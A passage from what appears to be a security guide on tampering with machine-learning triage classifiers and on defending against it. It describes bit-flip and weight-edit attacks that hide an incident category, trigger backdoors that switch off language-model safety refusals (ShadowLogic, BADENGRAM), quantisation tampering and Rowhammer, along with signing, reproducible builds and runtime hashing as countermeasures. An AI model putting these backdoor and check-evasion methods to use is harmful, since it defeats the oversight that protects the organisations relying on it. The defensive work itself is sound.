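The distribution of the biases looked much the same before and after the change, and Papusha and colleagues suggest that this kind of tampering may be hard to detect. That applies to someone who examines only the altered network, since subtracting the biases of a trusted copy would show every change.

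### Recent results on text and tables

Language models now do some triage, so attacks on them are more relevant here than attacks on image classifiers. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) describe what they believe is the first bit-flip attack that makes a language model give chosen false answers to selected questions without breaking the model. The two questions asked for the first president of the United States and the highest mountain in the world. The main experiments changed only the last layer, which has the same form as the one above, with one output for every word or part of a word. One of the three models was an eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, the same family and size as the best incident classifier in the Toronto hospital study. The attack on it took 13 or 14 bit flips.

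The penalty for damage elsewhere mattered here too, though not for every model. One model with 14 billion weights solved 65% of a set of school mathematics problems after an attack that used the penalty, and 38% after one that didn't. For another model, the penalty made no difference when the attack changed only the last layer.

The attack on that second model also needed fewer flips when the false answers were plausible. It took four flips to produce William Henry Harrison and Mount Chimborazo, and 32 to produce two names unrelated to the questions. The 32 flips did more damage to the model's other abilities. The plausible names already ranked fairly high among the model's candidate answers. By the same logic, the easiest incidents to hide in triage would probably be those that the unaltered classifier only just escalates.

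Attacks with no particular target are easier to carry out than targeted ones, and much easier to notice. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that reduced ten networks, including four language models, to guessing without knowledge of any weight's value. The networks were most vulnerable in a few small groups of numbers, such as biases, that quantized models keep at high precision while rounding the rest. In one image network, a random flip in these groups lowered accuracy by a median of 75 points, while the median drop from a random flip among the ordinary weights was zero. Random damage therefore tends to be either harmless or obvious, so a classifier that loses one category and otherwise works is unlikely to have got that way by accident.

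None of these studies edits the weights of a text or tabular classifier to hide a whole category of incident. Guo and colleagues come closest for text, but they changed the answers to only two questions, whereas a category such as T contains many different incidents. For tabular data, the closest case is the planting of rules in tree models. The unlearning results make an attack on a whole category plausible, but none of these experiments measured its side effects on a triage classifier.

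### What happens to the totals

A classifier can stop recognising a rare class with almost no effect on its overall accuracy. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) trained a network to identify vehicles by their sound. Relabelling 48 of about 9,600 recordings from truck to car made the network classify 95.7% of trucks as cars, yet overall accuracy was 87.6% with and without the false labels. Trucks made up less than 3% of the recordings, so misclassifying all of them could lower overall accuracy by at most 3 points. Dahme attacked the training data, but the same arithmetic applies to tampered weights.

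Dahme states this limit as a rule for any method of attack. The rule holds for errors on the hidden class but does not cover errors the attack causes on other classes. T-BFA lowered accuracy by ten points while hiding a class that made up 0.1% of the images, so a careless attack can still show up in the totals.

The running example assumes that the attack changes only T's misses, which rise from 4 to 180. T's miss rate rises from 2% to 90%, and the overall miss rate from 2% to 3.76%. The number of correct verdicts falls by 176, from 79,800 to 79,624, so accuracy drops from 79.80% to 79.62%.

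Each change equals T's share of the relevant incidents multiplied by the 88-point rise in T's miss rate. T accounts for 2% of the deserving incidents, which gives 0.02 × 88 = 1.76 points. T's deserving incidents make up only 0.2% of all incidents, which gives 0.002 × 88 ≈ 0.18 points.

Chance could explain the fall in accuracy. If errors are independent, monthly accuracy at a service of this size should vary by about 0.13 points in either direction, so a fall of 0.18 is unremarkable. The rise in the overall miss rate is more than ten times its expected variation and would clearly indicate a problem, but the service can't calculate that rate unless someone reads the closed incidents.

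The change may not lower accuracy. T also contains 800 harmless incidents, and if they are typical, the healthy classifier needlessly escalates 178 of them. A change that lowers T's scores will also close many of these, and each one counts as a corrected mistake. If it closes 160, the service loses only 16 correct verdicts overall, which lowers accuracy by less than 0.02 points. If it closes all 178, accuracy rises very slightly. A team that judges new versions by accuracy, or by the number of needless escalations, could approve the tampered model as an improvement.

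### A whole category, part of one, or a trigger

An attacker may need to hide only some T incidents, such as those from one customer or one hospital ward. An analysis of triage should include this case, which falls between the two that *ObfusBFA* (2025) distinguishes, namely attacks on inputs of one class and attacks on inputs that contain a trigger.

Suppose one customer accounts for 30 of T's 200 deserving incidents, and the altered classifier misses 27 of those. Or suppose the attacker only needs two incidents in a month to go unread, and marks them with a trigger. The figures for the month would be:

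| What the change hides | T's misses | T's miss rate | Overall miss rate | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing (healthy model) | 4 | 2% | 2.00% | 79.80% |
| Nearly all of T | 180 | 90% | 3.76% | 79.62% |
| One customer's T incidents | 30 | 15% | 2.26% | 79.77% |
| Two T incidents with a trigger | 6 | 3% | 2.02% | 79.80% |

Hiding the whole category leaves the most evidence. If the change also closes most of T's harmless incidents, escalations from T drop from about 374 a month to about 38, which is visible without reviewing any incidents. Rescoring any set of ordinary T incidents and comparing the results with their recorded scores will also reveal the change.

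The model itself may also contain evidence. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, took image classifiers that had supposedly unlearned a class and adjusted only the last layer, without using any real images. With several unlearning methods, this restored much of the ability to recognise the class, so the earlier layers could still tell it apart. The same result in a triage classifier would be reason to suspect that someone suppressed T near the output, but not proof, because a network that has never seen a class can sometimes learn to recognise it this way too. Dehghani and colleagues therefore compare each result with a network trained without the class. The class was easier to recover than in that network with only some of the methods.

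Hiding a subgroup produces a weaker signal in T's totals but a strong one when T is split the right way. The customer in the table has a miss rate of 90%, while T's other customers stay at about 2%. A test built from those other customers' recorded T incidents would pass, because those incidents would score normally. The defender has to split T by customer, site or detector version to find the gap. With enough splits, some small group will look bad by chance, so the defender needs to recheck any suspicious group with fresh incidents.

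An attacker can change the weights so that the classifier miscategorises incidents containing a particular trigger and handles ordinary incidents as before. In *Subnet Replacement*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2021) replaced less than 0.05% of an image network with a part that responds to a small visual pattern. Across ten separately trained networks, accuracy on normal images fell by an average of 0.31%, while the share of images with the pattern assigned to the attacker's chosen class rose from 0.77% to 96.01%. Routine monitoring by category would miss a change of this kind. It could still be detected by comparing the altered file with the trusted copy or, if anyone finds the missed incidents, by noticing something unusual they have in common.

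The attacker has to get the trigger into the incident in a form that the model reads. AACT works from rates and counts, so a special phrase in an alert would have no effect. A language model that reads the full text of a report is much more exposed, and its trigger doesn't have to be a fixed phrase. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) covers attacks in which the trigger is a concept that can be worded in many ways. If the concept is a supplier or a ward, the trigger also defines the subgroup, so splitting T by that field would reveal the trigger.

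Triggers can also fail in a way that helps the defender. Dahme converted the relabelled truck recordings to images and added a visual mark intended as a trigger. The network then misclassified 94.87% of trucks both with and without the mark. About a quarter of the truck examples had false labels, and the network could no longer recognise trucks reliably. An attacker who uses the training data to plant a trigger in a rare category may hide the whole category by mistake and leave more evidence of the tampering.

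In theory, a trigger can be impossible to find by studying the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves this for certain kinds of model, under standard cryptographic assumptions, when the attacker trains the model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to neural networks whose weights the buyer can read, provided that the honest version would also have been deliberately scrambled. A buyer of such a model has no clean version to compare it with. An organisation that approved a clean model and kept a trusted copy is in a better position, because adding a trigger later changes the file and therefore its digest.

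## Verify the model files before they are loaded

Before a server loads a triage classifier, it should check that every file is identical to the one the organisation approved. This check will detect edits made to the weights in the registry, in the deployment pipeline or on the serving disk, even if nobody knows which incidents the edits hide. It works equally well whether an edit hides all of category T or only incidents that contain a trigger.

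The procedure has six steps:

1. After training and conversion, a program computes a digest of every file in the release. A digest is a short fingerprint that a hash function derives from the file's contents.
2. The program writes the file names and digests into a list, the manifest.
3. An authorised person or job signs the manifest with a private key.
4. The registry records the version number, the digest of the manifest and the names of the people who approved the release.
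5. Before loading the model, each server checks the signature, confirms in the registry that this version is the current one, recomputes the digests and compares them with the manifest.
6. If a file differs, is missing or doesn't appear in the manifest, the server raises an alarm and does not start the model.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its publication. It recommends verifying the model as late as possible, ideally just before the server loads the files into memory. A server that checks its files only when it downloads them would miss later changes on its own disk. Even with a check at loading time, an attacker has a brief chance to swap a file if the program reads it once to compute the digest and again to load it. The program can prevent this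 by reading the file into memory once and using that copy for both steps.

The sixth step needs a plan for the incidents that keep arriving. If the server only logs a warning, a tampered model will keep closing T incidents until somebody reads the log. If the server stops and every incident goes to staff, they will face 100,000 a month in the running example instead of 29,800. An attacker could then flood the queue by corrupting a single file. It is safer to hold new incidents briefly while the server fetches the trusted copy from separate storage and checks it in the same way.

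### What a digest and a signature each prove

SHA-256, the most common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a digest, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one leaf value in a tree model from −0.8 to +0.8 produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest. A matching digest therefore shows that the file is identical to the one whose digest was recorded.

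A matching digest doesn't prove where the recorded digest came from. Someone who can write to the registry could replace the weight file and record the new file's digest, and the comparison would still succeed.

Signing the manifest makes tampering detectable. The signer computes a signature from the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed this exact manifest. An attacker without the key can still edit the manifest, but can't produce a valid signature for the edited version.

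The server also has to check whose signature it is. An attacker can sign a tampered release with a key of their own, and that signature will be valid. The server therefore needs a list of accepted keys or identities, stored where the deployment account can't change it.

### OpenSSF Model Signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that an OMS signature is a separate file with two main parts: a list of every file in the model with its digest, and a signature that covers the whole list. Because the signature is separate, it works with any model format and leaves the model files unchanged.

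In a triage release, the signed list of digests might cover the weights, the label map and the feature code. If someone edits the label map, its digest no longer matches the one in the list. If they also update the list, its signature is no longer valid. Signing the list as a whole also prevents someone from combining this year's weights with last year's label map, which would be possible if each file had its own signature.

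The format became available in 2025, and several large publishers now use it or have tried it:

- The OpenSSF group released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) reported in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*.
- NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that the chip maker has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.
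- Google's model-sharing site Kaggle tested a version that signs models automatically during upload, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025).
- IBM released its Granite 4.0 language models with signatures in October 2025, as Crouse (2025) reported in *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* now gives instructions for verifying models up to Granite 4.2.

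*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers on open model-sharing sites rarely sign the entire release, so an organisation that fine-tunes a public base model may have no publisher's signature to check. It can still compute digests when the model arrives and sign its own manifest, but this protects only against changes made after that.

Publishers' signatures have a similar limit. NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, so the signature protects a model on its way to customers, but not between training and signing. No publisher's signature covers changes a customer makes afterwards, so fine-tuned weights need a new manifest and a new signature.

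### Sign everything that can change a verdict

Teams that verify only the weights can miss tampering with the computation graph, the part of a model release that lists which calculations to perform and in what order. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) demonstrates this attack in ONNX, a common format for moving models between programs. The attack adds steps to the graph that check the input for a secret phrase and, when it appears, alter the numbers that pass between the model's layers.

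Schulz and colleagues used this to switch off the safety refusals of two language models. Before the change, neither model complied with any of the harmful test requests. Afterwards, when the phrase was present, one complied with 62% of them and the other with 70%. The original weights stayed the same, so a digest of the weights alone would have matched. The extra steps added about 5 milliseconds to a 400-millisecond response time, a delay few people would notice.

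They also cite an earlier attack of the same type on a network that identifies people. The altered network failed to recognise one specific individual when the trigger was present. An attacker could similarly add a step to a triage classifier that lowers the raw score of every T incident enough that the service closes it, without changing any weights. If the source category is among the model's inputs, this step would not affect similar categories, unlike a change to the last layer's weights.

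The defence is to include the graph in the manifest. Teams should compute the graph's digest after the last optimisation step, because optimisation software rewrites the graph. Optimisation can also introduce errors. Schulz and colleagues cite a test of more than 500 models in which nearly 30% of the classification networks gave less accurate or otherwise different results after optimisation. Teams should therefore test and sign the optimised version.

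*Conjunctive Poisoning* describes the same gap in templates, the short files that wrap a user's text before a language model reads it. Publishers often sign the weights or the packaged program but not the templates, and the paper's attack works through these unsigned files. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would block the attack.

A check that covers most of the weights can still miss an attack. Some recent language models have a memory component, a large table of learned values with extra weights that feed those values into the main network. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BADENGRAM*, planted a trigger in one such model by changing six groups of these extra weights, 0.019% of the model's total. With the trigger present, the model complied with 47.8% of harmful requests in one test set and 64.0% in another, compared with 0.9% and zero without it. The attack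 left the table and the main network unchanged, so a team that verified only those two would have found nothing wrong.

For a triage classifier, the manifest should cover at least the following:

| Part of the release | What it does | How a change could hide category T |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, in every component | Determine the score | Lower the scores of T incidents |
| Computation graph | Sets the order of the calculations | Add a step that lowers the score when T appears |
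| Tokenizer (text models) | Splits text into numbered pieces | Give "password" the number of a harmless word |
| Feature code (other models) | Turns an incident into numbers | Rename T, so that its history disappears |
| Label map | Translates outputs into verdicts | Swap T's label with that of a minor incident type |
| Calibration | Converts raw scores into realistic probabilities | Shift the conversion for T alone, if T has its own |
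| Thresholds | Decide which scores lead to closure | Raise T's threshold, if T has its own |
| Instructions and templates | Tell a language model how to judge incidents | Add a sentence that calls T routine |

Thresholds and written instructions should also be signed. Because they change more often than weights, the team can list them in a second, smaller manifest and sign it again after each change. The server should then check both manifests.

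A manifest can't cover everything that affects a verdict. For example, it can protect the code that calculates AACT's investigation rates, but not the rates themselves. Detectors and suppression rules need their own change control.

Any files exempt from verification should be few and harmless. IBM's verification command, for example, skips the files that version-control software adds to the folder. If a team excludes a whole settings folder because its contents keep changing, an attacker can tamper with the files in it without the check detecting the change.

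### Decide who can sign

If the account that writes to the registry can also use the signing key, an intruder who takes over that account can sign the tampered model, and every server will accept it. The same risk exists if a retraining job signs its own output automatically. A separate account should therefore do the signing, and AI agents that can retrain or deploy the model shouldn't have access to that account.

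A traditional signing key stays valid for years. CoSAI warns that such keys can leak and let attackers sign malicious files, and gives the SolarWinds attack as an example. Keeping the key in a hardware device that signs files without releasing it makes theft harder, but an intruder who controls a connected computer may still be able to request signatures.

Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys that an attacker could steal. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the training job or developer proves its identity through an existing login system, and Sigstore then issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature's security therefore depends on both the login system and Sigstore's own software. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw that turned a single stolen login token into permanent signing access.

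Sigstore also writes every signature to a public log, which is meant to stop a rogue insider from secretly releasing models in the company's name. The log can't prevent a bad signature, and it only helps if someone checks it. A simple daily job could compare the log with the organisation's list of approved releases and report any signature without a matching approval. Organisations that don't want outsiders to see who signs their models and when can run a private Sigstore instance. They should then keep its log out of reach of the people who sign.

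Two-person approval protects against a single insider or a single stolen account. For example, the engineer who trained the model and an independent reviewer can each sign the manifest, and the servers can require both signatures. OMS signatures are separate files, so a release can include two. CoSAI suggests signing a model at the end of training and again at publication. If the digests differ, someone changed the model in between, and the team should be able to explain why.

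The second signature adds little if the reviewer approves the model without checking it, or looks only at overall figures, which tampering can even improve. A useful review compares the new version with the old one in each source category, using incidents the reviewer chose.

### Stop old versions from coming back

The signature on an old release stays valid, so an attacker can reinstate that release without editing a file or stealing a key. Sigstore's signatures are designed to remain verifiable after the certificate expires, so that users can check a model at any time.

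Suppose a service runs version 15, which misses 4 of T's 200 deserving incidents a month, while version 12 missed 60. If someone moves the "approved" label back to version 12, its files still pass verification because their digests match its manifest and the signature is genuine. Fogel and colleagues bind the digests in their manifest to a specific approved revision of the model. This prevents someone from passing off one revision as another, but the server still needs a way to check which revision is current.

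The registry can publish a small signed record that contains the current release number and the digest of that release's manifest. The record needs an expiry date, perhaps a week ahead, and the release team has to renew it. Without an expiry date, an attacker could restore an old record together with the old model. Each server can also store the highest release number it has accepted and reject anything lower.

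A team sometimes needs to return to an older version, for instance because the new one has a serious fault. It can approve the old files again under a new number, so that version 12 is released again as version 16. This release needs the same two approvals as any other and leaves a record. Without such a procedure, engineers will probably switch off the version check during the first emergency and may forget to turn it back on.

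### Rebuild quantised models exactly

Everything so far assumes that the server runs the same files that the organisation approved. If the model has been quantised, the server instead runs a new file with rounded weights, and the signature on the original file can't show whether anyone tampered with the weights during the conversion.

Signing the rounded file is necessary but doesn't solve this problem, because someone who tampers with a model during conversion can also validly sign the result (Liu and Tsai, 2026, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*). If repeating the conversion on another machine produces a different file, that doesn't prove tampering. Liu and Tsai tested this with llama.cpp, a widely used program for converting and running language models, and found that honest conversions can differ too.

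The differences come from how processors round. To calculate a × b + c, some round once after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others do both operations in one step and round only once, so the results can differ very slightly. During quantisation, llama.cpp divides the weights into small blocks and searches for the best rounding scale for each. A tiny difference can make the search choose another scale, which changes the stored weights in that block.

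Two untampered conversions of a model with 1.5 billion weights differed in 0.22% of the weights in a popular four-bit format, and in 0.056% in a five-bit format. A defender might tolerate differences of this size, and Liu and Tsai measured how much tampering that would allow.

Honest differences are mostly tiny. The median was 0.014 standard deviations of the weights in the same part of the model. Moving a randomly chosen four-bit weight by one rounding step typically changes it by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as much. Liu and Tsai therefore counted the weights that differed by more than 0.1. For the four-bit format, the smallest amount of randomly placed tampering that this test could reliably detect was:

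- 0.02% of the weights, or about 200,000 edits, if the defender knew which two computing environments had produced the files and they differed little.
- About 0.2%, or 2 million edits, if the defender had to allow for all the environments in the study.

These limits are high compared with the 13 or 14 bit flips that were enough to change Llama 3.1's answers in the previous section. A second test, which checks the largest difference at any single weight, makes a few large edits easier to spot. Untampered conversions never differed by more than 2.36 standard deviations at any weight, and moving one weight as far as the format allows produced a larger difference every time.

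But a careful attacker can stay below both limits. Liu and Tsai made many small changes to the weights for a single output word, none larger than 0.1 standard deviations. This made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and the method worked on two of three prompts. The attack resembles the change to the last layer described in the previous section. Liu and Tsai changed answers to single prompts and did not try to hide a category, so nobody knows how well the method would work against a triage classifier. Still, the result is a strong reason not to rely on a tolerance.

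Their remedy is to make the conversion reproducible, so that two untampered results match exactly. In their main test, one compiler setting, which forces the two-step arithmetic, made each of the four formats identical on two types of processor. It had no measurable effect on the model's quality. The setting was not llama.cpp's default as of September 2026, so a team has to switch it on.

The team also has to record everything else that affects the result:

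- the version of the conversion program, its build settings and the type of processor
- the number format for each part of the model, since a name such as "Q4_K_M" doesn't fully specify this
- the digest of the original weights
- the digest of the importance matrix, if there is one. This is a table of statistics that determines which weights the program rounds most carefully.

The team should also keep the importance matrix. When Liu and Tsai tried to recompute one from the same text and model, none of the 186 entries exactly matched the original, and using their version changed 141 of the model's 335 groups of weights.

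With this record, a second person can repeat the conversion on a machine that the first person doesn't control. Matching digests show that the first person didn't tamper with the weights during conversion. If the digests differ, even because of a single weight, the release stops until someone finds the reason. Organisations that convert their own models can start doing this now.

Converted models from the internet are harder to verify. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such models and found none that recorded the full build environment. They still worked out the missing details for four of the better-documented repositories and reproduced seven of eight files exactly. Most organisations, though, will find it easier to download the original weights and do the conversion themselves.

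Checking a random sample of the blocks is faster than checking all of them, but is likely to miss small edits. If an attacker alters *m* of a model's *N* blocks and the defender checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one altered block is about 1 − e^(−*km*/*N*). A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks. For a 95% chance of finding an altered block, the defender has to check about 810,000 blocks if 100 are altered, and nearly all of them if only one is.

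Tree models like AACT's are much smaller and can usually run without quantisation. When they do, the approved file and the running file are identical, so comparing their digests is enough.

### What a valid signature can't show

A signature shows that the file is the one somebody approved. If the approved model was already bad at recognising category T, it will still pass the signature check. CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Producers can add test results to the signed information, such as "missed 4 of 200 incidents in category T". The signature then proves who made that claim and that nobody has altered it since, but the claim could still be wrong.

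Liu and Tsai cite attacks that exploit quantisation. The attacker prepares the original weights so that the model behaves well until an honest conversion rounds them, and then misbehaves. Repeating the conversion reproduces the harmful file exactly, so the team should test the converted model as well as the original before approval.

Fogel and colleagues built a verifier to go with their attack. It checks a signed manifest, recomputes the digests and rejects the model if any file is missing, extra or changed. On the full model, which has 176 billion weights, it accepted the clean version, rejected the tampered one and identified exactly the six groups of weights they had changed. They also list what it can't detect.

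A signature check does not catch a model file that was already malicious when it was signed, such as a triage model trained on poisoned data or altered by an insider. The defence has to come from the review before approval, or from later checks on the classifier's decisions.

An intruder who controls the signing system or the build pipeline can produce a tampered release with a valid signature. Requiring two independent approvals, keeping a log, and repeating the conversion on a separate machine make this harder to do unnoticed.

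Someone can alter the copy of the model in memory after the files on disk pass verification, so the running model needs its own checks.

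## Check the model while it is running

A server may load its model once and run it from memory for weeks. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that authenticating a model at loading time doesn't guarantee that its weights are still intact when the chip uses them. Engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

A large neural network's weights can be changed after they are checked but before the model has scored anything. These models mostly run on a graphics processor (GPU), which has its own memory. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the main processor computes the digest and then sends the weights to the GPU. The check misses changes made during or after that transfer.

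An intruder with administrator rights can change the weights by writing to the running program's memory. An attacker without those rights may be able to change them by causing a memory fault.

### What Rowhammer can do to a model

Memory chips store each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in tightly packed rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program activates one row so many times in quick succession that charge leaks in the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. The program doesn't need permission to write to the memory it damages, but it must run on the same hardware, for instance as another customer's job on a shared GPU.

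Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. A single flipped bit cut one image network's accuracy from 80.26% to under 0.1%, and four other networks did as badly. They tried up to 50 flip positions in each network and reported the worst result, but on average eight attempts were enough to destroy nearly all the accuracy.

The damage depended on which bit flipped. The networks stored each weight as a 16-bit number with an exponent that sets its size. Flipping the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. Two other flips on the same card changed bits that hold a weight's finer digits, and no network lost more than 0.08 points of accuracy.

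Staff would soon notice a triage classifier this badly damaged. Hiding category T instead requires flipping a set of chosen bits, like the 27 flipped in T-BFA. The GPUHammer team found only eight weak cells in the four memory banks they tested, so an attacker would have struggled to place each chosen bit on a weak cell.

Weak cells are far more common than that. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) used a more intense form of hammering on four NVIDIA workstation cards and flipped about 73,000 to 378,000 bits per gigabyte with error correction switched off. On the A6000, about one bit in 75,000 flipped. They used the flips to crash the card and to take full control of the host computer. Someone with full control can edit any weight directly, so taking over the host is probably a more realistic route to a hidden category than flipping chosen bits one at a time.

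### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores a few check bits with each block of data. On these cards, one extra byte appears to protect every 16 bytes. ECC can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two, but if three flip, it may "correct" the block to another wrong value without warning.

On the A6000, ECC takes up 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. Systems with this type of card usually leave ECC off by default. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, NVIDIA's newer Hopper and Blackwell cards with ECC built into the memory chips turn it on automatically.

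ECC stopped GPUHammer but is not enough against GPUThor. With ECC off, GPUThor reports 387 blocks with two flipped bits and two blocks with three across the four cards. ECC could not have repaired any of them. With ECC on, which was possible only on the A6000, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset the card.

They also gained full control of the A6000's host with ECC on. One version of the attack used a three-bit error that ECC had silently miscorrected. Another relied on a delay of about 10 milliseconds between the card detecting a two-bit error and stopping the program. This second version needed a host with its IOMMU switched off. The IOMMU is the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach.

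According to a security notice from the research computing network OSG (2026), NVIDIA advises owners to use ECC and IOMMU isolation together, review who shares each GPU, and monitor memory errors and unexpected resets. A driver update alone won't fix the problem. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports the researchers' advice to treat a sudden rise in corrected errors as an attack in progress. This check takes little effort, but Lin and colleagues warn that the counter largely stops rising after a few thousand errors, and that silent three-bit errors don't trigger the card's replacement of damaged rows.

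ECC does not protect against an intruder who can write to memory normally. When a program stores a new weight, the hardware computes matching check bits, so the altered weight passes the ECC check.

### Hash the weights again at intervals

A program can detect both kinds of change by computing a digest of the weights in memory and comparing it with a recorded one. The digest from the signed manifest may not match even untampered weights, because software often rearranges weights as it loads them. The team can instead load the approved files on a clean machine with the same software, then compute and sign the digest of the weights in memory.

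The interval between checks determines how many incidents an altered model can score before anyone notices:

incidents scored, at worst = incidents per hour × hours between checks

The running example has 100,000 incidents a month, or about 139 an hour. If the change happens at a random moment, the average is half the worst case. The last column assumes the altered model misses 180 of T's deserving incidents a month.

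| Time between checks | Incidents scored, at worst | On average | T's misses, at worst |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 minute | 2 | 1 | under 0.01 |
| 1 hour | 139 | 69 | 0.25 |
| 1 day | 3,333 | 1,667 | 6 |
| 1 week | 23,333 | 11,667 | 42 |
| 1 month | 100,000 | 50,000 | 180 |

An hourly check is sensible for this service. Even in the worst case, the altered model has only about a one in four chance of missing a T incident before the check finds the change. With a daily check, it would miss about six, any of which could be the break-in the attacker wanted to hide.

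The time a check takes depends on the size of the model. Spoczynski and Melara say that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor takes several minutes. If it takes four, an hourly check occupies that processor 7% of the time, and the service scores about nine more incidents before the result arrives. Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing on the GPU, where the weights already are and memory is roughly ten times faster. They also arrange the digests in a tree, so that after an update the program recomputes only the branches that changed.

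At the same speed as in the four-minute estimate, hashing a 10-megabyte tree model takes about 25 milliseconds. The service could hash the model before classifying each incident, which would use about 42 minutes of processor time a month.

An intruder who knows the schedule of periodic checks can put the original weights back before each one. Random timing helps. If altered weights are in place 10% of the time, 24 randomly timed checks have about a 92% chance of catching them at least once. But an intruder who knows when their own alert will arrive may need the altered weights in place for only one minute, and an hourly check at a random time has a one in 60 chance of falling within it. The only sure way to catch this is to check the weights whenever the model uses them.

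### Early checksums for neural networks

Two designs from 2021 made such frequent checks practical on small devices. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) divides a network's 8-bit weights into groups, reverses the signs of some weights according to a secret key, then adds up each group and keeps two bits of the total. It compares these bits with stored ones each time the chip fetches the weights.

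On one ImageNet network, with 512 weights in a group, RADAR detected about 96% of flips and added 1.8% to the running time. On a smaller network with groups of eight, it added 5.3%. The attack used in these tests was meant to wreck accuracy, and it almost always flips the top bit of a weight. That changes the group's total by 128, which always changes one of the two stored digits.

Smaller changes are more likely to escape detection. Flipping the next bit down changes the total by 64, which alters a stored digit only about half the time. Flipping the lowest bit changes the total by 1, and the chance falls to about one in 128. Li and colleagues add a third digit to cover the second-highest bit and argue that an attacker restricted to lower bits needs many more flips. That is reassuring if the attacker can only flip bits by hammering, but an intruder who can rewrite the memory can make as many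 small changes as they like.

*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) checks each layer's weights with a short hash. It takes the weights in a secret order, combines each with the running result and looks up the next result in a shuffled table of 256 values. Changing one weight always changes the final value, while changing several has a one in 256 chance of leaving it the same. HASHTAG detected every attack in the main tests with no false alarms. On a small processor, checking took at most 0.03% of the time the network needed to classify an image.

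HASHTAG is this fast partly because it hashes only the layers where a flip does the most damage to overall accuracy. In one 20-layer network, hashing two layers was enough, and the attacks on overall accuracy mostly hit layers 1 and 7. The stealthy T-BFA attack hit the last layer of similar networks, so a defender worried about a hidden category should hash every layer. Hashing more layers takes longer, but the overhead for eight layers of the 20-layer network was still only 0.03%.

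Some newer designs also try to repair the damage. *SANAI* (2026) hides error-correcting bits inside the weights, which takes no extra memory. *BARE-AI* (2026) uses a chip's built-in performance monitors to find the affected layers, then corrects weights that look statistically unusual. This may work better against the enormous weights that GPUHammer produces than against a careful edit, which can keep every weight within its normal range. A triage service that has a trusted copy of the weights can reload it instead.

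### Codes that the chip checks as it reads

A message authentication code is a short value that a chip computes from a block of data and a secret key. The chip stores a code with each block of weights and checks it whenever it reads the block. An attacker who changes the weights can't compute a matching code without the key.

An attacker could still restore an old block together with its old code, the same trick as reinstating an old signed release. Designers prevent this by including a version number in the code, or by combining the codes in a tree and keeping the top value, the root, inside the chip. With a tree, restoring an old block produces a root that doesn't match the stored one.

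Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeDA*, calculate that an 8-byte code for every 64-byte block adds 12.5% to memory traffic. Combining a layer's codes into one reduces the extra traffic, but one earlier method gave the same result whatever order the blocks were in, so an attacker could shuffle them without failing the check. Xuan and colleagues prevent this by including each block's position in its code.

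SILK avoids most of the extra traffic by hiding the checks in the weights. While rounding a language model's weights to four bits, it adjusts some of their lowest bits so that each group of 512 weights satisfies a secret condition. Each condition also depends on the earlier groups, so moving a block of weights makes the check fail. The chip can start calculating before it has checked everything, but it holds back the results until the whole segment passes.

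SILK added 0.41% to the running time when reading all the weights of a small language model, compared with 1.95% for separate codes. The worst case among the individual calculations tested was 2.4%. The adjusted weights made the models less than 0.4% worse at predicting text on average. These figures come from a simulated chip design, so an organisation can't buy this protection yet. If it becomes available, the adjusted weights will need their own test and signature.

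### Attested enclaves, and who runs the check

All these methods depend on some part of the machine being secure. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker can't corrupt the core of the operating system, and Qi and colleagues assume that everything inside the chip is safe. An intruder who controls the host can defeat an ordinary hashing program without touching its code, by making the host send a stored copy of the expected digest when another machine asks for the digest of the weights.

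Another machine can request a hash of the weights combined with a new random number, so that the host can't reply with a stored hash. But an intruder who controls the host can keep a clean copy of the model, hash that copy and continue scoring incidents with the altered one, so the check has to run somewhere the intruder doesn't control.

If the classifier runs in a virtual machine, the software that manages the virtual machine can read its memory from outside. This works as long as the intruder hasn't taken over that software too. TechSpot notes that administrators can use the server's separate management controller to check the state of a GPU's error correction without going through the main processor.

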